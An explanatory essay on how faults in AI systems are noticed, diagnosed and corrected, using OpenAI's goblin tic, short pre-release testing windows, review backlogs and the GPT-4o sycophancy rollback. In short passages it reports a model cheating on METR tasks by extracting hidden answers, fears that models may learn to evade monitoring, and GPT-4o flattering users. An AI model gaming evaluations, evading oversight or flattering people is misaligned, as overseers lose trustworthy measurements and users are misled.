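# Irreversible decisions in AI development and the ability to correct them

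## How faults in AI systems are found and fixed

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set these by training, in which a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs score well on some measure. Nobody can read the finished weights the way an engineer reads source code, so developers discover many of a model's faults only after people have started using it. Much of AI safety in practice consists of finding and fixing such faults. Some decisions make this harder because they speed up change beyond what people can check, prevent a return to an earlier state, hand work to processes nobody can inspect, or eliminate alternatives.

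Correctability and reversibility are separate properties of a decision. Correctability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably people can notice a mistaken decision and put it right. Reversibility is whether they can restore the earlier state. A developer that cannot undo a training run can often still give the model an instruction that suppresses the unwanted behaviour, roughly as OpenAI did in the spring of 2026.

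### A small fault, from first sign to repair

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI staff began counting its verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had run into a few of each. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look especially alarming, and staff did not pursue it for a few months.

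GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures more often. A second analysis found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting available at the time, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. This suggested that the cause lay in how OpenAI had trained the setting. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training strengthens the high-scoring behaviour. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs on the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

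The model also mentioned goblins to users who had never chosen the Nerdy setting. The team tracked mention rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this spread to a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some playful outputs contain goblins, and developers reuse the model's outputs as examples for later training, which makes goblins even more likely.

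OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its training examples already held many goblins. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex. They added a written instruction against the habit, which left the weights as they were. (OpenAI also published a command that strips the instruction out again, for users who like goblins.)

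The case contains the four steps that any correction goes through: noticing the fault, diagnosing its cause, repairing the cause, and restoring a working system to the people who use it. Correction time is their sum, counted from the fault's first appearance:

correction time = time to notice + time to diagnose + time to repair + time to restore

OpenAI retired Nerdy about four months after the first count of goblin mentions, and it thinks the habit may have begun before that count. GPT-5.5 had still not been fixed at the end of April, if a fix means removing the habit rather than instructing the model to hide it. The habit did little harm, but the way it spread is worrying. A more harmful habit could also pass from a narrow reward into general behaviour and then into the next model's training data, and its discovery might also depend on one researcher happening to ask for an extra word in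 the count.

Finding a fault can take longer than fixing it. In August 2025, the answers of Claude, Anthropic's model, began to get worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* attributes this to three separate infrastructure failures. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes the bugs as intermittent, which presumably made them harder to notice. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that engineers had found the causes and deployed a mitigation for each by 12 September, and marks the incident as resolved on 17 September. Noticing and diagnosing the problems therefore took up most of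 the roughly six weeks. The faults were in the infrastructure around the model, which engineers can change without any training.

The steps do not have to come in order. A developer that keeps checkpoints, or saved copies of a model's weights from different points in training, can restore one first and diagnose the fault later, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flawed update of GPT-4o in April 2025. This approach was of little use for GPT-5.5, because returning to a checkpoint from before the goblin data would presumably have meant repeating all the later training just to remove a verbal tic.

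### Decisions, harms and actions

People use "irreversible" to describe developers' decisions, harms and AI agents' actions, and they often switch between these uses when arguing about AI.

A developer can reverse a decision without undoing the harm it caused. The preprint *Beyond Remediation* defines a harm as effectively irreversible when restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within the time that matters for governance. One of its examples is the destruction of a person's reputation by AI-generated defamation. The company can quickly withdraw the model that produced the defamation, but the victim's reputation stays ruined. Conversely, publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is the standard example of an irreversible decision, since no one can recall the copies, but it hurts nobody if the model is harmless.

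An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a payment system. Whether its actions can be undone depends largely on the backups and permissions people set up in advance. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production server holding live customer data. Without a snapshot or backup, the data may be gone for good. If the system logs each operation before applying it, or keeps every older version of the data, the deletion is only an inconvenience. TMTPost (2026) reported a real loss in which a forced deletion command skipped the safety prompts and the recycle bin and erased years of a developer's source code. In sandbox tests, the fault recurred every time a folder's path contained a space.

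Correctability is also easily confused with corrigibility. In AI safety, a corrigible system is one that does not resist when people modify it or shut it down. Corrigibility is a property of the AI, whereas correctability is a property of a decision and the arrangements around it. *What if the dangerous moment isn't when AI gets smarter*, from a small independent research group, explains why a corrigible AI does not guarantee correctable decisions. It describes an agent that people can switch off at any time and that never resists. If the agent sends payments or deletes data faster than reviewers can catch mistakes, the damage is done before anyone switches it off. The group's crude measure is the rate of irreversible actions multiplied by the delay before correction. An agent that makes 20 payments a minute, under a reviewer who needs half an hour to spot a bad one, can make 600 payments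 before it is corrected.

The group proposes keeping the system running while people temporarily remove its power to deploy code, make payments, write files or grant permissions. It concedes that it has no clean evidence that this helps in real systems and does not know how to set the thresholds that would trigger it. The distinction between a correctable model and a correctable decision holds up without this remedy. It also applies in reverse, since a model that would resist retraining if it could may still be part of a fully correctable decision, as long as its developer has kept it off every outside system and can delete it.

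### Degrees of reversibility

Almost no decision is completely reversible or completely irreversible. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of physical, strategic, legal, financial or political reversal. Its examples range from the use of force to binding adjudication, though appeal courts overturn binding rulings fairly often. Decisions in AI development differ mainly in how long reversal takes, what it costs and what consent it requires.

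A developer can quickly add a line to GPT-5.5's instructions to address its goblin habit, but removing the habit from the weights takes longer because it requires further training. A company that reports a fix may mean either.

The cost of changing course is clearest when a public service depends on a supplier. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) explains that a public service leaving its cloud provider would have to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace the identity and monitoring services, rebuild whatever it had fine-tuned, and retrain its staff. A state can keep full legal authority over the service and still have no practical way to change providers without disrupting it.

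Some reversals need the agreement of people who have no reason to give it. To take back published weights, a developer would need everyone with a copy to delete it. Organised interests can also block a reversal, even though it may still be technically possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how constituencies form around a technology and then obstruct efforts to control it because they want the technology to continue.

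### Collingridge's dilemma

That last observation restates an older one. In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling (2018) quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The goblin habit passed through both stages in half a year. In November it was presumably easy to remove but did not seem worth the trouble. By the time it did, it was in the next model's training data.

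Authors who write about responsible innovation cite the dilemma constantly and, Genus and Stirling complain, seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. His response to the dilemma was not a call for better forecasts. He took from Karl Popper the view that error is an unavoidable part of being human, and concluded that decision-makers should prefer options whose errors they can find quickly and correct cheaply. He gave this some structure:

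- A decision has a low control cost when the remedy for it, should it prove mistaken, costs little to apply. Where nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, since a mistake then wastes less.
- A technology is insensitive to error when people need little time to discover and remedy a mistake, and when the mistaken choice ends up costing little more than the right one would have.
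- Keeping several technical options open avoids reliance on any one of them, and so leaves more room to change course.

He also named features that make a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital requirements and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These features bring economies of scale while things go well, but they make it slow and expensive to respond when a decision turns out to be wrong. Choosing flexibility therefore means giving up some efficiency.

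AI scores rather unevenly on this list. Training a leading model resembles Collingridge's bad examples because it takes a great deal of capital and specialised data centres. But a copy of a checkpoint costs almost nothing to keep, whereas an old nuclear plant can't be stored in case its replacement disappoints. Preserving old versions, and the ability to run them, therefore gives a developer a cheap form of correction that the engineers Collingridge described lacked. Deleting them gives up one of the few ways in which AI is easy to control.

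Collingridge also noticed that competition hinders correction. When rivals all optimise the same trajectory, fewer options remain and influential people lose the habit of questioning the one they are on. This seems to apply to AI companies with little adjustment.

Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over decisions about it. They also find a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to require fast, large-scale change. A rule that favours small, correctable steps can therefore itself be a serious mistake when delay causes harm.

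### Four kinds of decision

Collingridge's criteria are for choosing between options, and they do not classify the ways AI developers lose the ability to correct their systems. A draft post about "irreversible operations" offers a rougher scheme that does, with four classes. It defines an irreversible operation as any system-level action that permanently reduces the future options for correcting the system within acceptable bounds of time, cost, legal exposure, trust and governance capacity.

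In the class of faster change, a team ships more often because that feels safer and more responsive, but evaluation and review don't speed up. Incidents begin to recur faster than the team can validate fixes. Rollback, a return to an earlier version known to work, is still technically possible, but so much else has changed that it no longer helps. In the class of lost rollback, the procedures exist on paper, but people skip the rehearsals, backups cover less, and other systems come to depend on the current version. The rollback then fails when an incident requires it.

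The draft illustrates control passing to opaque processes with a model that approves a loan or blocks an account immediately, while human review comes days later, after the decision has taken effect. To illustrate fewer alternatives, it gives only a short list: a single vendor, a single model, a single pathway, and so no fallback.

Each class comes with a proposed indicator and with warning levels:

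- For faster change, the indicator is the ratio of consequential updates shipped to reviews completed. The draft sets a yellow warning above 3 and a red one above 10.
- For lost rollback, it is how often the team rehearses a rollback and how often the rollback succeeds, with yellow below 90% success and red below 50%.
- For opaque control, it is the share of critical decisions that pass through components nobody can audit or override in time, with yellow above 20% and red above 50%.
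- For alternatives, it is the degree of reliance on one actor, model or supplier, with yellow above 60% and red above 90%.

The draft calls these numbers optional and provisional, and gives no evidence for any of them. The only validation exercise it mentions concerns Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid. LessWrong, an online forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place, rejected the draft with an automated notice, citing its rule against work written by a language model or relying heavily on one. It is not entirely clear who wrote the draft. It describes itself as part of the Force-Information-Time framework, by the independent researcher Qien Huang. In *Force-Information-Time*, Huang offers the framework as a language for asking how systems accumulate structure and become hard to change, and disclaims any ability to forecast. The post about the agent that acts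 faster than its reviewers comes from the same project and links to a code repository under Huang's name, but its writers speak as a group.

The definition also fits the examples badly. It requires a permanent loss of options, but a team that ships too fast can slow down later, and a team that has skipped rehearsals can still hold them. The examples mostly describe a gradual erosion of options, which becomes permanent only if an incident happens before the team corrects course. The four classes also overlap, since a company that hands its engineering to AI agents will probably ship faster too. The classes can still serve as headings for sorting cases, but the warning levels need changes before anyone adopts them.

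Two more formal treatments from 2026 divide the ground differently. Shu and Wei care less about what developers do than about what an AI system has the authority to do. They would deny it the power to take irreversible decisions, to control critical resources such as compute clusters or weapons directly, and to expand its own permissions without outside approval. Part of their case is simple probability. If each of N independent actions has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such contribution is

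1 − (1 − p)^N

If each action has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a loss, the chance of at least one loss in ten thousand actions is about 63%. This is a good reason to distrust low error rates per action. However, the calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for copies of a single model because they are likely to fail on the same inputs. Real losses may therefore be rarer than the calculation implies and come in clusters.

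Their main theorem is that people stay in control as long as all three limits hold. The proof establishes less than the word "theorem" suggests, because it argues that the limits cap the AI's control and then more or less assumes that this cap is below the level of human control. The text also refers to "the uploaded source text", which seems to be left over from drafting with a language model, so the polished notation isn't evidence of careful work.

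Tran treats the problem as an institutional one in a review of 72 references on digital sovereignty and related fields. He separates "authoritative corrigibility", whether evidence of a fault can reach a body with the power to order a correction, from "retained option value", whether a technically, contractually and organisationally feasible alternative still exists. The second is related to what economists call quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open when one will learn more before having to make it. The first exposes a gap in the four steps, which assume that whoever notices a fault can get it repaired. This may well be false in a ministry that rents its model from a foreign supplier. Tran acknowledges that the national indicators he analyses largely do not measure how well correction works or whether exit is feasible.

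The fourfold division has the advantage that each class does its main damage at an identifiable point in the correction of a fault.

| Class of decision | Step it damages most | How |
|---|---|---|
| Faster change | Noticing and diagnosing | The next update arrives before checks on the last one finish, and several changes could explain the same fault |
| Lost rollback | Restoring | No earlier version works any longer, so users live with the fault until a repair is ready |
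| Control passed to opaque processes | Noticing and diagnosing | People see results, often late, and cannot trace how the system reached them |
| Fewer alternatives | Repairing and restoring | Only one supplier can make the repair, and nothing else can take over in the meantime |

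## Releasing changes faster than they can be checked

A shorter feedback cycle can mean that people learn of faults sooner, which helps them correct those faults. It can also mean that developers release changes more often. This makes correction harder unless correction time also falls, because more changes build on each fault before anyone repairs it.

A developer can learn about problems sooner without releasing changes sooner. It can monitor an unchanged version more closely, or try a new version on a small group of users first. People easily confuse faster feedback with faster releases because releasing a product is one of the main ways to learn what is wrong with it. Faster feedback would have helped Anthropic when Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, but releasing more often would only have given its engineers more changes to rule out.

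### Three illustrations

The numbers in these calculations are invented, and each calculation leaves out something important.

*Illustration 1: changes on top of a fault.* Suppose a team's correction time is 28 days. The number of later changes that land on top of the faulty one is then

later changes = correction time ÷ update interval

If a fault goes unnoticed for 28 days, weekly updates will have added 4 later changes, and daily updates will have added 28. If nobody knows which update introduced the fault, engineers have 5 updates to check in the first case and 29 in the second. Daily updates also make the fault harder to undo, because restoring the version before it means giving up the 28 later updates, some of which may be repairs.

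However, a daily update may contain a seventh of the work in a weekly one, so the total amount of change is the same and each update is simpler to examine when something goes wrong. Engineers who have saved every version can also search by halving. They test the middle version, discard the half of the updates that cannot contain the one that caused the fault, and repeat. This takes at most 3 tests for 5 possible causes and 5 tests for 29. The method works badly for intermittent faults, because a faulty version may pass its test.

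*Illustration 2: a review backlog.* Suppose a company makes 10 consequential changes a week and can review 8. The backlog grows by 2 a week, so after 26 weeks, 52 of its 260 changes are unreviewed. If changes go live before review and reviewers take the oldest first, a fault introduced at that point will run for six and a half weeks before a reviewer looks at it.

The calculation treats all changes as equally risky, but a sensible team reviews the dangerous ones first and lets the trivial ones wait. Some waiting changes will need no review because a later update replaces them. The calculation also assumes that review capacity is fixed. Reviewers can get through 10 changes a week by reading each one less carefully, which clears the recorded backlog but leaves faults in the product.

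*Illustration 3: a fault that grows.* If a fault's effects double every 3 days, they grow 16-fold in 12 days. If they double every 1.5 days, they grow 256-fold in the same time. In general,

growth = 2^(correction time ÷ doubling time)

Fast rollouts matter here because they can shorten the doubling time, for example by exposing more users to the fault each day.

Most faults do not grow like this, and those that do eventually run out of users to affect. The calculation also leaves out that a fast-growing fault is easier to notice. Suppose people notice each fault once it has grown 64-fold and then need 6 days to repair it. They notice the faster fault after 9 days and the slower one after 18. When repaired, the faster fault has grown 1,024-fold and the slower one 256-fold. The faster fault is still worse, but by a factor of 4 rather than 16.

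### Wiener's argument

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a general version of this point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they might not understand it before it has finished its task. Human criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react to what he sees.

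Wiener also gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the factory at any time, but he lacked the information he needed to see that he should. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient has working muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An off switch therefore gives people little control unless they find out in time that they need to use it.

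One response is to monitor fast systems with equally fast instruments. The factory owner could have had daily stock figures, and an automatic monitor can halt a computer system far sooner than a person can. This works well when somebody has worked out in advance what a fault would look like, but less well for faults that nobody expected, such as OpenAI's goblins.

Wiener was writing about machines in operation, whose speed may be the whole reason for using them. A company, by contrast, chooses its release schedule and can release less often if checks fall behind, although it may lose business to competitors. His argument therefore gives a reason to match the pace of releases to the pace of checking, but little guidance on what that pace should be.

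### Time for testing before release

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says testing sometimes took less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

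All these accounts rest on one newspaper report with unnamed sources. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the loss, because testers of a later model can reuse methods that GPT-4's testers had to invent.

Published figures on how long outside evaluators had access to models are firmer evidence. The blogger miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from developers' and evaluators' reports, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

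| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch |
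| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures show that access was short, but not that it steadily declined. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier. The list is a poor basis for ranking the companies because it includes only published durations and the evaluators did different kinds of work.

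The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5 comes closest to this, since METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release, though it is unclear whether METR kept access for all four weeks.

Evaluators given one to three weeks can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run existing tests and try some prompts, but they usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat tests that failed. For example, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give any formal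 assessment.

Longer access has drawbacks too. Charnock and colleagues point out that it ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, so that the evaluators end up having tested a version nobody will use. Freezing the model would reduce this last problem but lengthen the delay.

Releases now follow one another quickly enough for the delay to matter. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Opus 4.5 56 days later on 24 November, and Opus 4.6 73 days after that, on 5 February 2026. A delay of twenty business days would take up half of the shorter gap. A problem can also spread to later models before it is corrected. The goblin habit in an OpenAI model had spread to two later models by the time the company removed its cause.

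More time for testing would not resolve every uncertainty about a model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

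It also warned that further training might teach models to evade monitoring rather than to behave well. METR thinks evaluators cannot rule this out with ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. So if a developer gave outsiders a month but showed them only the model's outputs, they still could not tell whether the model had learned to evade monitoring.

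Sometimes outsiders get no time to test a model before its release. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had worked with the company on earlier models, so this may be an exception. But it shows that the access in the table depends on the developer's consent.

### Review at one software company

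The best measurements of review under pressure come from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

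The researchers estimated the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising as developers used the tools more. The cautious estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The raw average slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but that increase includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company.

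Review did not keep up:

- The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.
- The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at around half.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

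These percentages understate the growth in pull requests merged without human review because the total was also growing. If the share without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its starting level, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment from a person also rose, but only by roughly two-thirds.

The company avoided a permanent backlog by sending fewer changes through careful human review, an option that Illustration 2 leaves out. The waiting times are consistent with this. Among merged changes that got a substantive human review, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merging in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The equivalent figure for all merged changes peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because so many changes now skipped that review.

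It is less clear that any of this did damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, they were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the missing reviews had been catching many serious bugs, we would expect some sign of it in these measures. Automated reviewers may have caught those bugs instead, or the human reviews may not have been catching much.

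But people reverse only the faults they notice, and a company that reads less of its own code may notice fewer of them. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, which is a fair reading, though a slow accumulation of faults would produce much the same results over this period.

The size of the effect on output is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily. The review figures only describe trends at one company, which was unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use. A company with less AI-written code would presumably have been under less strain.

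A larger but shallower dataset suggests that the volume of changes matters more than whether an AI wrote them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a human review. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference reflects who these people are.

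### The case for releasing quickly

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) sets out OpenAI's case for releasing models gradually, which it calls iterative deployment. The company argues that a developer cannot anticipate everything people will do with a model, so some faults will appear only in use. In OpenAI's view, it is better to find these faults through a series of modest releases, while the stakes are low, than all at once after years of private development. Gradual release is also meant to give the public and governments time to understand the technology and adapt to it.

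This is a strong argument, and the cases so far support much of it. OpenAI learned of the goblin habit from users' complaints, and it was able to withdraw its flawed GPT-4o update soon after release. A company that tested privately for another year might have found neither fault, and would have had less practice at fixing faults like these. Research also continues while releases are delayed, so a slower schedule could produce larger jumps between versions, and each jump would bring more new faults to diagnose at once.

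The argument works best for faults that users can see and that do little harm before someone fixes them. Users will complain about a strange metaphor but not about getting help with a cyberattack. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the balance of benefits and harms might shift as systems grew more powerful, in which case it would change its plans for continuous deployment. A developer can also learn a good deal from restricted use, without a public release. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal deployments with bringing relevant incidents to light.

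Software engineering offers a second argument for speed. DORA, a research programme now at Google, has surveyed software teams for years about how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes fail and how quickly the team restores service. Its main finding, set out in *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), is that speed and stability tend to go together. The teams that released most often also had fewer failed changes and recovered faster.

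The usual explanation is batch size. A small change is quick to review, and if it breaks something, engineers have few places to look and can remove it without disturbing anything else. Frequent releases also force a team to automate its tests and practise its rollbacks. On this account, the team that updates daily in Illustration 1 would never take 28 days to correct a fault, so holding correction time fixed while updates speed up leaves out the main benefit of updating faster.

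This objection is largely right about well-run software teams, though the evidence for it is correlations in survey answers. Good engineers may simply release often and break little, in which case releasing more often would not make a weaker team's software more stable.

DORA's findings on AI fit this view less well. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. The 2025 report put adoption at 90%, as He and colleagues note, and found that AI use was now associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. DORA describes AI as an amplifier, strengthening organisations that already work well and worsening the weaknesses of others.

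Larger batches may be part of the reason. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 as AI use spread. Developers were releasing changes more often, but DORA's argument depends on those changes also getting smaller. DORA's older results therefore don't apply to every increase in speed.

The argument applies only partly to AI models. A company can change a model's instructions or the software around it in small steps and undo each one. New training is a much larger batch because it alters a great many weights at once, and no engineer can remove only the part that caused a fault. The company can switch back to the previous model, but it then loses every improvement in the new one.

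### When speed helps correction

Releasing faster helps when correction speeds up by at least as much. A team that moves from weekly to daily updates and wants to release no more than 4 further changes before correcting a fault has to cut its correction time from 28 days to 4. Smaller changes will provide part of that reduction, and the rest has to come from better monitoring, saved versions that still work, and enough people with time to read what they approve.

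Fast correction helps only if the harm is still small when people notice it. A developer can limit the harm by releasing a new version to a few users first and expanding access only after their reports have come in. If the first failure could do lasting damage, for example by giving an attacker a working weapon, a fast correction can't make up for skipping the test before release.

Releasing changes faster does the most harm when a company's own figures don't show that checking has declined. At the company in the study, the number of merged changes and the reversal rate both looked healthy while the number of changes without human review rose about ninefold. A company that wants to know whether it is releasing changes faster than it can check them should count the changes that had no human review and find out how long known faults took to correct.

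It can then slow down when the count gets too high. OpenAI slowed down in a similar way in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for them. It restarted a large run on 28 August. A company that tracked its correction time might have had reason to slow down before the incident.

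## Going back to an earlier version of a model

When a new version of a model turns out to be faulty, the developer can often stop the problem fastest by restoring the previous version. But this requires much more than the old weights, and the old version may have the same fault.

### What a rollback needs

To put an old version back in front of users, a developer needs:

- A saved checkpoint, and software that can still load it. Somebody clearing out storage may delete the file, and engineers who rewrite the software may never check that it still runs old models.
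- The instructions, tools and safety filters that went with the old version. Teams rewrite these for each new model. If they discard the old ones, the old model has to run with its successor's, a combination nobody has tested.
- Enough chips to run it. After a launch, companies move their hardware to the new version and find other uses for whatever is left over.
- Customers whose own systems still work with it. Businesses adjust their prompts and code to each new model, and some come to rely on features that the old one lacks.
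- Someone with the authority to order the rollback, who knows that they have it and answers the phone on a Sunday night.

All of these can lapse while people are busy with other work, so a developer has to try a rollback before an incident to know that it works. (Published weights are beyond the reach of any rollback.)

*The Cost of Reversal*, a personal blog post on tianpan.co, recommends that customers specify an exact model version instead of accepting the supplier's current default. They can then run a replacement alongside the old version and compare the two before switching. They control when they switch only until the supplier withdraws the old version.

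Restoring an earlier model is not enough for many AI agents, because they keep records from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such agents, whose records include memories, permissions, passwords and unfinished commitments. A faulty model might save a false note, or a procedure that worked once but is dangerous elsewhere. Restoring the old weights doesn't remove these records, and the old model may act on them. The team therefore also has to roll back the records and trace any payments or messages the agent has already sent. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that researchers had focused more on accumulating and retrieving such records than on governing or recovering them. They call rollback the rarest capability, though they do not claim that their collection is complete.

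### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one rollback in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

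OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed a few days later and explains what had changed in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first account had given a simpler explanation, that it put too much weight on short-term feedback.

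The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive evaluation and A/B results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

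The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A flattering model could be expected to do well because the test measured something close to what the training had rewarded. A larger test of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the flawed update.

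After the launch, events moved quickly. The last step before OpenAI's longer explanation comes from The Decoder (2025), which reported Altman's announcement.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong |
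| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its longer explanation while still investigating the causes |

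The correction was complete about five days after the release began, and OpenAI took roughly three of those days to notice the problem. The previous version had been in use until that week, so its supporting software still worked and customers had had no time to adapt to the new one. Even so, the switch took a day, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Other companies would probably need at least as long to restore a version that had been out of use for months.

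The rollback also cost users the fresher data, and it could not undo anything that people had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional trial phase for users. These steps address the right weakness, which was that the people who warned OpenAI before the launch could not stop the release.

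### A rollback that made the failure worse

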